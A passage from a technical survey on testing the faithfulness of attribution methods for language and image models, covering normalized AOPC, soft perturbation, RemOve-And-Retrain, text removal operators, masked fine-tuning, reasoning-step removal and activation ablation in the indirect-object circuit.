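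Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by the logarithm of the whole reply's probability given the full prompt, divided by its probability when that token is unknown. To get the second probability, they average the reply's probability over every token that could fill the position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token there. They propose this as an attribution method, which again shows how similar attribution methods are to the tests used to evaluate them.

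The result can also depend on which parts of the input are ranked. On one benchmark, Yuan and colleagues found that two methods, ReAGent and HETA, scored almost the same on insertion when they ranked only image patches, with areas of 0.505 and 0.497. When they ranked image patches and words together, the area was 0.371 for ReAGent and 0.489 for HETA.

### Why scores from different models don't compare

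Researchers have often used AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare it across models, and showed with small functions why such comparisons can fail. Each function takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and returns 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

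$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Each input's correct attribution is its weight. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from largest weight to smallest gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Edin and colleagues leave the initial drop of zero out of the average, so the comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the score is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the one for $f_2$ scores higher only because $f_2$ relies on fewer inputs.

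Interactions between inputs have an even larger effect. The limits for $f_1$ and $f_2$ follow from their weights. For two functions with interactions, $f_3$ and $f_4$, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal:

| Function | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
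| $f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best possible ranking for $f_3$. Removing $x_1$ immediately lowers the output of $f_4$ by 0.7, but it doesn't lower the output of $f_3$ as long as $x_2$ is still there.

Trained models differ in the same way. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose to rescale the score between the two limits:

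$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Finding the exact limits means trying every order, which is practical only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, beam search builds up the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but one dataset of news articles needed 1,000. With five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

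Rescaling changed the rankings of models considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.25 between the old and new comprehensiveness rankings on that news dataset. The rankings of attribution methods within a single model mostly changed little, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. So the fault casts doubt on claims that one model is more faithfully explained than another, but much less on claims that one method beats another on the same model. Some differences between models remained after rescaling. The best attribution method reached 0.75 on one film-review classifier and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier combines words in ways that attribution methods can't represent, but they haven't tested this.

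### Removing words in proportion to their scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking or the set of top words. If two methods both choose "like" and "movie" as the top two words, they get the same score at that cut-off, even if one gives nearly all the credit to "like". Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft perturbation to use the importance scores themselves. They also hoped that partially removing words would keep the input closer to normal text.

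They start from the vector $x_i$ that represents each word and set a random part of its numbers to zero:

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For sufficiency, $q$ is the word's attribution $a_i$, so a word with an attribution of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector's entries. For comprehensiveness, $q$ is $1 - a_i$, so the same word keeps about 20%. If $D$ is the resulting drop in the output and $D_0$ is the drop when every vector is zero, soft comprehensiveness is $D/D_0$ and soft sufficiency is $1 - D/D_0$. Higher is better for both, unlike ERASER's sufficiency, where lower is better.

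Zhao and Aletras compared the soft scores with the older hard ones by counting how often an attribution method's explanation scored better than a random one. It did so in 52.9% of cases with soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% with hard comprehensiveness, and in 46.2% and 34.9% with soft and hard sufficiency. Soft perturbation was better on this measure, but its best result was barely more than half. Either the scores are weak measures of explanation quality, or many of the explanations were hardly better than random.

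The soft scores also have a fault of their own, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps most of the text in the sufficiency test, and the model will do well on it whether or not the scores are right. Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a version of the test that keeps or removes whole word vectors:

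| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores ranked second among the eight methods compared because they kept four times as many words as DeepLIFT, which is related to the gradient methods.

The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, and choose $\alpha$ so that

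$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, have an average of 0.47. With $\alpha = 2$ they become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.33. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

Huang and Chan applied the corrected scores to Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with five datasets for each. On sufficiency, random scores now had the lowest average of nine methods for both models, as they should. Corrected comprehensiveness was less convincing, because random scores still beat three methods on one model and two on the other. The paper plots Llama's curves for one dataset of short film reviews, where most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the text was involved. Huang and Chan can't say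 whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

### When the scores disagree

Even without these faults, two deletion-based scores can favour different attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

Insertion and deletion already rank explanation methods differently on images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports the area under both curves for a range of heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. XRAI, which scores whole regions, had a better insertion area than DeepLIFT (0.40 against 0.28) but a much worse deletion area (0.086 against 0.014). Across seven of the methods, the two rankings are close to opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. On small images of handwritten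 digits, however, LIME and XRAI were the bottom two of the seven on both scores.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that deletion and insertion favor different kinds of heatmap. Deletion starts from the full image, and the probability falls quickly when a sharp heatmap concentrates on a few decisive pixels. Insertion starts from an almost empty image, where a more spread-out heatmap helps by also restoring secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to a real image.

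Similar disagreements appear with language models. On questions about short stories, Zhao and Shan found that attention did far better than random scores by soft comprehensiveness but slightly worse by soft sufficiency, averaged over six models. In Huang and Chan's corrected results, Grad-ELLM ranks first of nine methods by average comprehensiveness but seventh by sufficiency, on both models. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the words a model needs for its answer may not be enough to produce it.

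Other reversals are harder to explain by the difference between the two questions. On one of the two models, comprehensiveness scores are between about 1.6 and 2.4 for a dataset of yes-or-no questions and below 0.82 for the other four datasets. That one dataset dominates the average, and without it Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth. ReAGent, Zhao and Shan's attribution method, won 17 of the 18 averaged comparisons in their own evaluation, which used the uncorrected scores. With Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency, it came eighth of nine on both models, ahead only of random scores. The correction may not fully explain this drop, because Huang and Chan used different models and ran ReAGent with far fewer steps to save computing time.

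## What it means to remove a word

Every deletion score depends on a removal operator, the rule for what replaces a removed part of the input. For images, the replacements have included grey squares, random colours and blurs, but the classifier's training data may have contained nothing like them. If the classifier's confidence falls, the replacement may have hidden the evidence, or the altered image may be off-distribution, meaning too unlike the training images for the output to be informative.

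### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing heatmaps by training a new classifier on images with pixels removed. The test, called ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain"), starts with a trained classifier and a heatmap method. The researcher computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the heatmaps marked the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. Because it was trained on images altered in the same way, low accuracy should mean that information is missing rather than that the images are unfamiliar.

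Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet and from bird and food datasets. They tested 18 heatmap methods and also ran a reverse version that keeps the top pixels. In total, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

One experiment removed pixels at random by replacing their values. The original ImageNet classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact images. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

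Three common heatmap methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method), seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped the retraining. With retraining, they did worse than choosing pixels at random at every level of removal on all three datasets, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the classifier. SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares those heatmaps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

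### What a ROAR score measures

The retrained network is different from the one the heatmaps were supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the stronger objection that, because ROAR measures a series of retrained models, its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than they reflect any particular model.

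A toy experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference, although they use it to argue for retraining. Each example has 16 numbers, only four of which carry information about the label. All 16 also contain the same random noise, in different proportions. A ranking that puts the four informative numbers last ought to score badly. Without retraining, though, removing numbers in this order quickly lowers a linear model's accuracy. With ROAR, accuracy holds until the 12 uninformative numbers are gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR detects that the ranking is wrong. But a linear model fitted to such data will generally also give weight to the uninformative numbers, because they help it cancel the shared noise. The original model relied on them, so a faithful explanation should reflect that. The retrained model stays accurate because it can cancel the noise with the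 four numbers it has left.

Redundancy causes a related problem. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its left ear. A faithful heatmap marks the left ear, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the right ear. Accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap gets a poor score.

The retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a heatmap marks exactly the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a grey patch in the shape of a bird.

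Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across nine heatmaps and baselines, three datasets and three levels of removal. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions, had the same bias: blurring improved its score in 78 comparisons and the filter in 76.

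A small example from Song and colleagues shows how this is possible. The input is two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. Half of the models rely on the first flip and half on the second, and each model's heatmap marks the flip it relies on. ROAR then removes the label information only half the time. If the heatmap always marks the first flip instead, ROAR always removes the label information and the score improves. This new heatmap is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them.

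In photographs, the shape of the removed area greatly affects accuracy after retraining. Song and colleagues replaced half the pixels in photographs of birds, choosing the pixels without reference to any model. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% when the replaced pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle. A rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave some of every part visible. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the picture. Some of those two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of their heatmaps rather than their faithfulness.

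### ROAR for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text classifiers. They replaced the highest-ranked words with a mask token, which marks a blank. They did not delete the words because deletion changes the length of the text, which can itself be a clue to the label.

Madsen and colleagues also dealt with redundancy. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful attribution might rank "great" first, but after "great" is masked, a retrained model can still recognise praise from "liked". Their recursive ROAR therefore masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, computes new attributions with it, masks another 10%, and repeats. If the attribution method is faithful, the second round should pick out "liked". On the toy data with 16 numbers, using a linear model's weights as the explanation,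 recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the numbers in the correct order, and ordinary ROAR did not.

For each method, they plotted accuracy (or F1, depending on the dataset) against the share of masked words and compared the curve with the one for random masking. Their summary score, the relative area between curves, is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked}}$$

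The score is 0% for a method no better than random masking and 100% for one that removes all the useful information at the first step. The table gives some results for a recurrent network with attention and for RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. The SNLI task is to classify how two sentences relate. SST contains short film reviews, IMDB contains long ones, and bAbI-3 contains artificial stories, each with a question.

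| Dataset | Attention, recurrent | Gradient, recurrent | Integrated gradients, recurrent | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SST | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

On SNLI, integrated gradients is worse than random for the recurrent network but the best method for RoBERTa. On bAbI-3 it is the worst method for both, although its negative score for RoBERTa is very uncertain. Hooker and colleagues' results had varied little across their image datasets. For text, Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method in general. Attention, which Jain and Wallace had judged unfaithful, was among the better methods on most datasets.

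Retraining on masked text can also leak the label. Suppose the attributions explain the correct label, so that "bad" ranks high in negative reviews but low in positive ones. After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and the retrained model can learn to associate it with praise. Accuracy may then rise as more words are masked, as it did slightly for RoBERTa on bAbI-3. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

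Like the original, recursive ROAR evaluates a type of model on a task and can't evaluate one particular trained model. It is also impractical for large language models, since each point on the curve requires training a new model.

### Ways to remove a word

A word such as "dull" can't be blurred by degrees, as a photograph can. Removing a word can also produce an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. Without "not", "The film is not bad" becomes "The film is bad", which any review classifier can process easily. The classifier's output will change, but the change reflects the new sentence as well as the absence of "not".

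BERT and RoBERTa have a mask token, which stands for a blank. In pre-training, their first stage of training, they learn to predict about 12% to 15% of the tokens in a text, and the mask token replaces most of these. During fine-tuning, which trains them further on a particular task, they may then lose what they learned about the mask token. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that they only predict the next token, and most of these have no mask token.

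Researchers have used at least six removal operators for text:

| Operator | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text without the word | The text may be ungrammatical or mean something else |
| Mask token | A token for a blank in place of the word | Often unfamiliar after fine-tuning, and missing from most decoder-only models |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the word's embedding | The embedding doesn't correspond to any word |
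| Attention mask | The full text, but other positions can't read from the removed word | Ordinary training rarely hides single words in this way |
| Marginalization | Many versions of the text with likely replacements, whose outputs are averaged | Slow, and the replacements may restore the evidence |
| Infilling from other texts | Words taken from other examples | The new words may carry evidence of their own |

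Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced marginalization for text because a zero vector produces a sentence unlike anything in the training data. A language model proposes words for the gap, and the classifier's outputs count in proportion to how likely each word is:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, p(y \mid x_{i \to w})$$

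Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by $w$. The replacements read naturally, but this can hide a word's effect. For "lifeless" in "A dull and lifeless film", the language model may propose "boring" or "slow". The classifier's average output then barely changes, and "lifeless" gets a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it. So marginalization measures how a word differs from what its context predicts, which isn't quite the same as measuring the effect of its absence.

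Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five of these operators, excluding infilling from other texts, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, one of sentence pairs and one of film reviews. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each operator and measured the drop in accuracy. Because each operator removed the same words, they took a larger drop as a sign that the altered text was further from the model's training data.

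The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 5.48 percentage points, for RoBERTa on sentence pairs. A zero vector lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than a mask token did, for BERT on film reviews, and marginalization was regularly more than ten points behind the best operator. Marginalization's low rank suggests that accuracy depends on more than how strange the altered text is to the classifier. If 80% of a review is missing, a language model may fill the gaps with fluent praise for a film the critic disliked, and a classifier that correctly identifies the new text as positive will still get the original label wrong.

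### Why a strange input is a problem

Hooker and colleagues objected to altered inputs because nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find this reason too weak. They argue that with one trained model the cause is clear, since the researcher replaced some words and that changed the output. What the model would have done if such texts had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

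They offer another argument, which runs as follows:

1. An attribution that comes from removing words compares the output for the real text with the output for an altered text. So does a score such as comprehensiveness.
2. The altered text usually contains something that never occurred in training on the task, such as a mask token.
3. The training data therefore doesn't settle how the model responds to it. The response depends largely on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the developer's choice of settings.
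4. People expect an attribution to tell them what the model has learned to treat as evidence for its answer.
5. The attribution, or the score, therefore conveys something other than what people take it to convey.

Jacovi and Goldberg had called explanations of this kind "socially misaligned".

Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and records how much the predicted probability drops. The altered input is always a lone mask token, which the classifier was never trained to classify. Suppose the classifier gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive and the mask token 0.90. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.05. After training with another random seed, the mask token might get 0.30 and the importance would be 0.65, although both models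 learned the same thing about "wonderful".

The argument depends most on an assumption about what people expect from an attribution, which Hase and colleagues state but don't test. An engineer who wants to know how a deployed system reacts to incomplete text may be looking for the response that Hase and colleagues regard as a distortion. The claim that training doesn't determine the model's response is also too strong for BERT, because its pre-training included the mask token. But pre-training taught BERT only to predict the missing word, and a blank has no dictionary meaning that links it to a sentiment.

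### Training on masked text

To fix this, Hase and colleagues propose showing the model such inputs during training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Because the tokens are chosen at random, no attribution method influences the training, so one model can be used to test them all.

This mattered much more than the choice of operator. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost vanished. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

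However, explanation scores often got worse when models were trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues searched for explanations by drawing random sets of words from each text and keeping the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness scores averaged 55.8 points for standard BERT models and 31.6 for models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with unfamiliar texts. Part of the standard models' high score therefore came from their erratic response to such texts.

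Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, covering five datasets and both kinds of training, by as much as 21.5 points. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. LIME's explanations were therefore far from the best available by that measure. This doesn't mean that random explanations are better than LIME's, because the search optimises the same score that the test reports. Only a more systematic search, which starts from ten random sets and improves each by small changes, consistently beat random search. Hase and colleagues recommend it for models trained on incomplete texts, whose scores they consider worth optimising.

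Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, take the same approach further. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, from 0% to 100%. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, although it needed up to about twice as much training. On fully masked texts, the new models matched a rule that always picks the most common label, which is about the best possible result when every word is hidden. An ordinary model did worse than that rule.

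Masking the words that an attribution method picks out differs from masking random words, so Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the resulting texts were familiar to the model. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked texts, then used a statistical test to see whether the activations on texts masked by each method fell within the usual range. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. A few datasets failed at 100% masking, and Madsen and colleagues think this is because the test was based on few fully masked texts. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, but earlier studies hadn't checked at all.

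Methods that mask words did best with these models, as might be expected on a test that also masks words. On short film reviews, masking each word in turn scored 171% on the relative area between curves, compared with 106% for integrated gradients and 40% for plain gradients. The methods that score above 100% can do so because they distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it. Removing only the supporting words can push the model to the wrong answer, which is a worse result than it would get with no text.

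*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and limits how much the test may remove. If fine-tuning removed at most 10% of the input, a test on a 50-word text removes no more than five words. When the attribution marks 20 words, the test removes five of them at random and averages the results over many random choices. This keeps the altered texts close to those used in fine-tuning. But if the 20 words repeat the same evidence, removing five of them may change the model's output very little.

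To check whether their scores work, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable attribution and added more and more random noise, so that the correct order of quality was known. They then compared this order with the one given by each score when it removes the most important parts. A correlation of −1 is perfect here, and +1 means that the order is exactly reversed:

| Test data and attribution method | Plain deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
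|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| Larger photographs (Tiny ImageNet), Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

In the first row, plain deletion and ROAR both gave noisier heatmaps better scores. For text, Zheng and colleagues tested a recurrent network on film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Plain deletion already recovered the correct order almost perfectly on both, which left F-Fidelity little to improve. The problem that motivated the method in vision didn't show up in this test on text. But detecting added noise is fairly easy, and a score that can do it might still fail to separate two good attribution methods.

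These methods require a developer who can fine-tune the model. If the developer then deploys the fine-tuned version, as Madsen and colleagues intend, the scores apply to the model that people use. If the fine-tuned version is used only for testing, as in F-Fidelity, the scores apply to a model that differs from the original, though less than a retrained one would. For decoder-only models, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding mask tokens to the training data or stating in the prompt that some words are redacted, but they leave this to future work.

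### Testing the model as deployed

Basu and Chakraborty (*ICE*, 2026) leave the model unchanged and vary the removal operator instead. They argue that anyone auditing a deployed system needs to know about that system, not a version trained to cope with missing words. Their method also takes minutes per model and dataset, while they estimate that F-Fidelity takes hours.

They keep the top 20% of the tokens, apply an operator to the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

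$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction, and the score for the empty input is the baseline. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so 0.22 of the original 0.28 difference remains, or 79%. They then do the same with 50 random sets of two tokens. The attribution's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, so beating 46 of the 50 gives a win rate of 92%. Random attributions should average about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call win rates above 60% faithful and those below 50% anti-faithful.

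One operator deletes the other tokens. Another, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that indicate a label. In the film example, retrieval infill lowers the surviving share from 79% to 39% and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, using 500 examples from each dataset. The first five rows below are all the cases in which the attention win rate crossed 55%, their threshold for positive evidence:

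| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had one of the best results with deletion, about equal to gradients, but did worse than random with infilling. The win rate for gradients barely changed, from 83.7% with deletion to 83.4% with infilling. On long film reviews, infilling gave higher win rates than deletion for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a long review's words badly damages it.

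Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating a gap between them as uncertainty, which is sensible because neither operator is clearly right. They say infilling keeps the input in-distribution, but their example of an infilled text, "gorgeous a seductive an", has the length and vocabulary of a normal review without the grammar. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses language models to write the altered texts instead. Its results were consistent across different generators but not across simpler ways of replacing tokens. It found natural text particularly important for testing models not fine-tuned on the task.

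Replacing tokens with a mask substitute worked worst in ICE. On GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted, but 12.9% when they were replaced with the unknown-word token and 13.4% with the padding token. Basu and Chakraborty say that masking makes the output of models like GPT-2 degenerate. The win-rate formula also counts ties as losses, so if the model gives nearly the same output whatever words are left, any attribution will have a low win rate.

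With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those involved gradients. In "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", for instance, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" highest and had a win rate of 0% with both operators. But six of the 18 may be no worse than chance, because their win rates were within three points of 50% and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for selected results extend up to 5.5 points either way.

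The wording of the prompt also affects the results. On short film reviews, the win rate of attention in GPT-2 was 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly, barely better than guessing, so there may have been little reasoning for an attribution to reflect.

### Removing steps of reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Basu and Chakraborty apply their method to these chains by removing whole sentences and asking the model for a new answer. This needs no access to the model's weights, so it works for commercial models too. They measure how often removing steps changes the answer more than a random comparison does (necessity), and how well a few steps preserve it (sufficiency). They combine the two as

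$$\text{reasoning capacity} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

A high value means the answer depends on many of the steps. In preliminary tests on school mathematics problems, one unnamed model scored 0.86 and answered 93% correctly, while another scored 0.01 and answered 95% correctly. Basu and Chakraborty call the second model's reasoning decorative. The result suggests that its answers didn't depend on the written steps, but the model may have solved the problem again when some of them were missing. A chain also scores lower if several steps state the same intermediate result, even if the model used them all.

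Removing sentences instead of tokens can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. In a test with 50 problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's necessity score was 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for steps.

Scores for removing words also need to be compared with the effect of random removal. Basu and Chakraborty compared verdicts based on this test with those from ERASER's raw scores on 120 combinations of model, reasoning task and measure. The two disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only ERASER's score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%, because removing random parts of the reasoning usually did at least as much damage.

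## What it means to remove an internal activation

Testing a circuit raises the same difficulty as deleting words. To find out whether a few attention heads are enough for a task, a researcher has to switch off the others, but the later layers still need a vector from each of them. The researcher has to choose a replacement for each missing vector, and that choice can change whether the remaining heads appear to be enough.

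### Ways to overwrite an activation

Write $A(x)$ for the activation that one part of the model, such as an attention head, produces on the input $x$. The common kinds of ablation replace it as follows:

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What it destroys | What it keeps or adds | Closest match for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including values that are the same for every input | Nothing | Zero vector for a word |
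| Noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, with random $\varepsilon$ | Part of the information | The rest of it | Blur |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$ | Whatever varies between the reference inputs $x'$ | Whatever they all share | Grey patch of the average colour |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for another input $x'$ | Whatever is specific to $x$ | What the inputs share, plus details of $x'$ | Infill from other examples |
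| Optimal | The constant $a^*$ that changes the output least | Whatever is specific to $x$ | Whatever a constant can supply | None |

Removing an activation by setting it to zero replaces it with an arbitrary value. Part of an attention head's output may hardly change from text to text, and training adjusts the later layers to that constant part. Setting the output to zero removes the constant part along with the information about the text.

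Mean ablation keeps the part of an activation that is constant across the reference inputs, which the researcher chooses. If those inputs are all English sentences about landmarks, the average activation can still encode that the text is in English and about a landmark, but it no longer identifies the particular landmark.

Resample ablation also keeps what the inputs share, but it adds information about the other input. Researchers often choose another input that differs from the original only in the detail under test, like the prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this counterfactual ablation and classes it as partial, because the replacement depends on the original prompt and may contain information about it.

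Adding noise to an activation also removes only part of its information. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. When Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2-XL, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%. It fell to 8.7% when they used constant vectors instead of the noisy ones, which suggests that the noise had left some information about the subject.

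The matches with input operators are approximate. Image classifiers usually receive pixel values from which the average colour has already been subtracted, so a patch of the average colour is also a patch of zeros. Zero and mean ablation therefore barely differ for image inputs, but the difference matters a great deal inside a language model. Blurring resembles noise in that the result depends on the original and coarse information survives. Infilling, like resampling, uses replacements that the model really encounters, but they may carry evidence of their own.

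### The circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They built prompts like this from 15 templates and subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

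The proposed circuit has 26 heads and three main steps. Duplicate token heads respond to the second "John" and write the position of the first one into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John". Name mover heads at the end of the sentence then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads, which take over if the name movers stop working.

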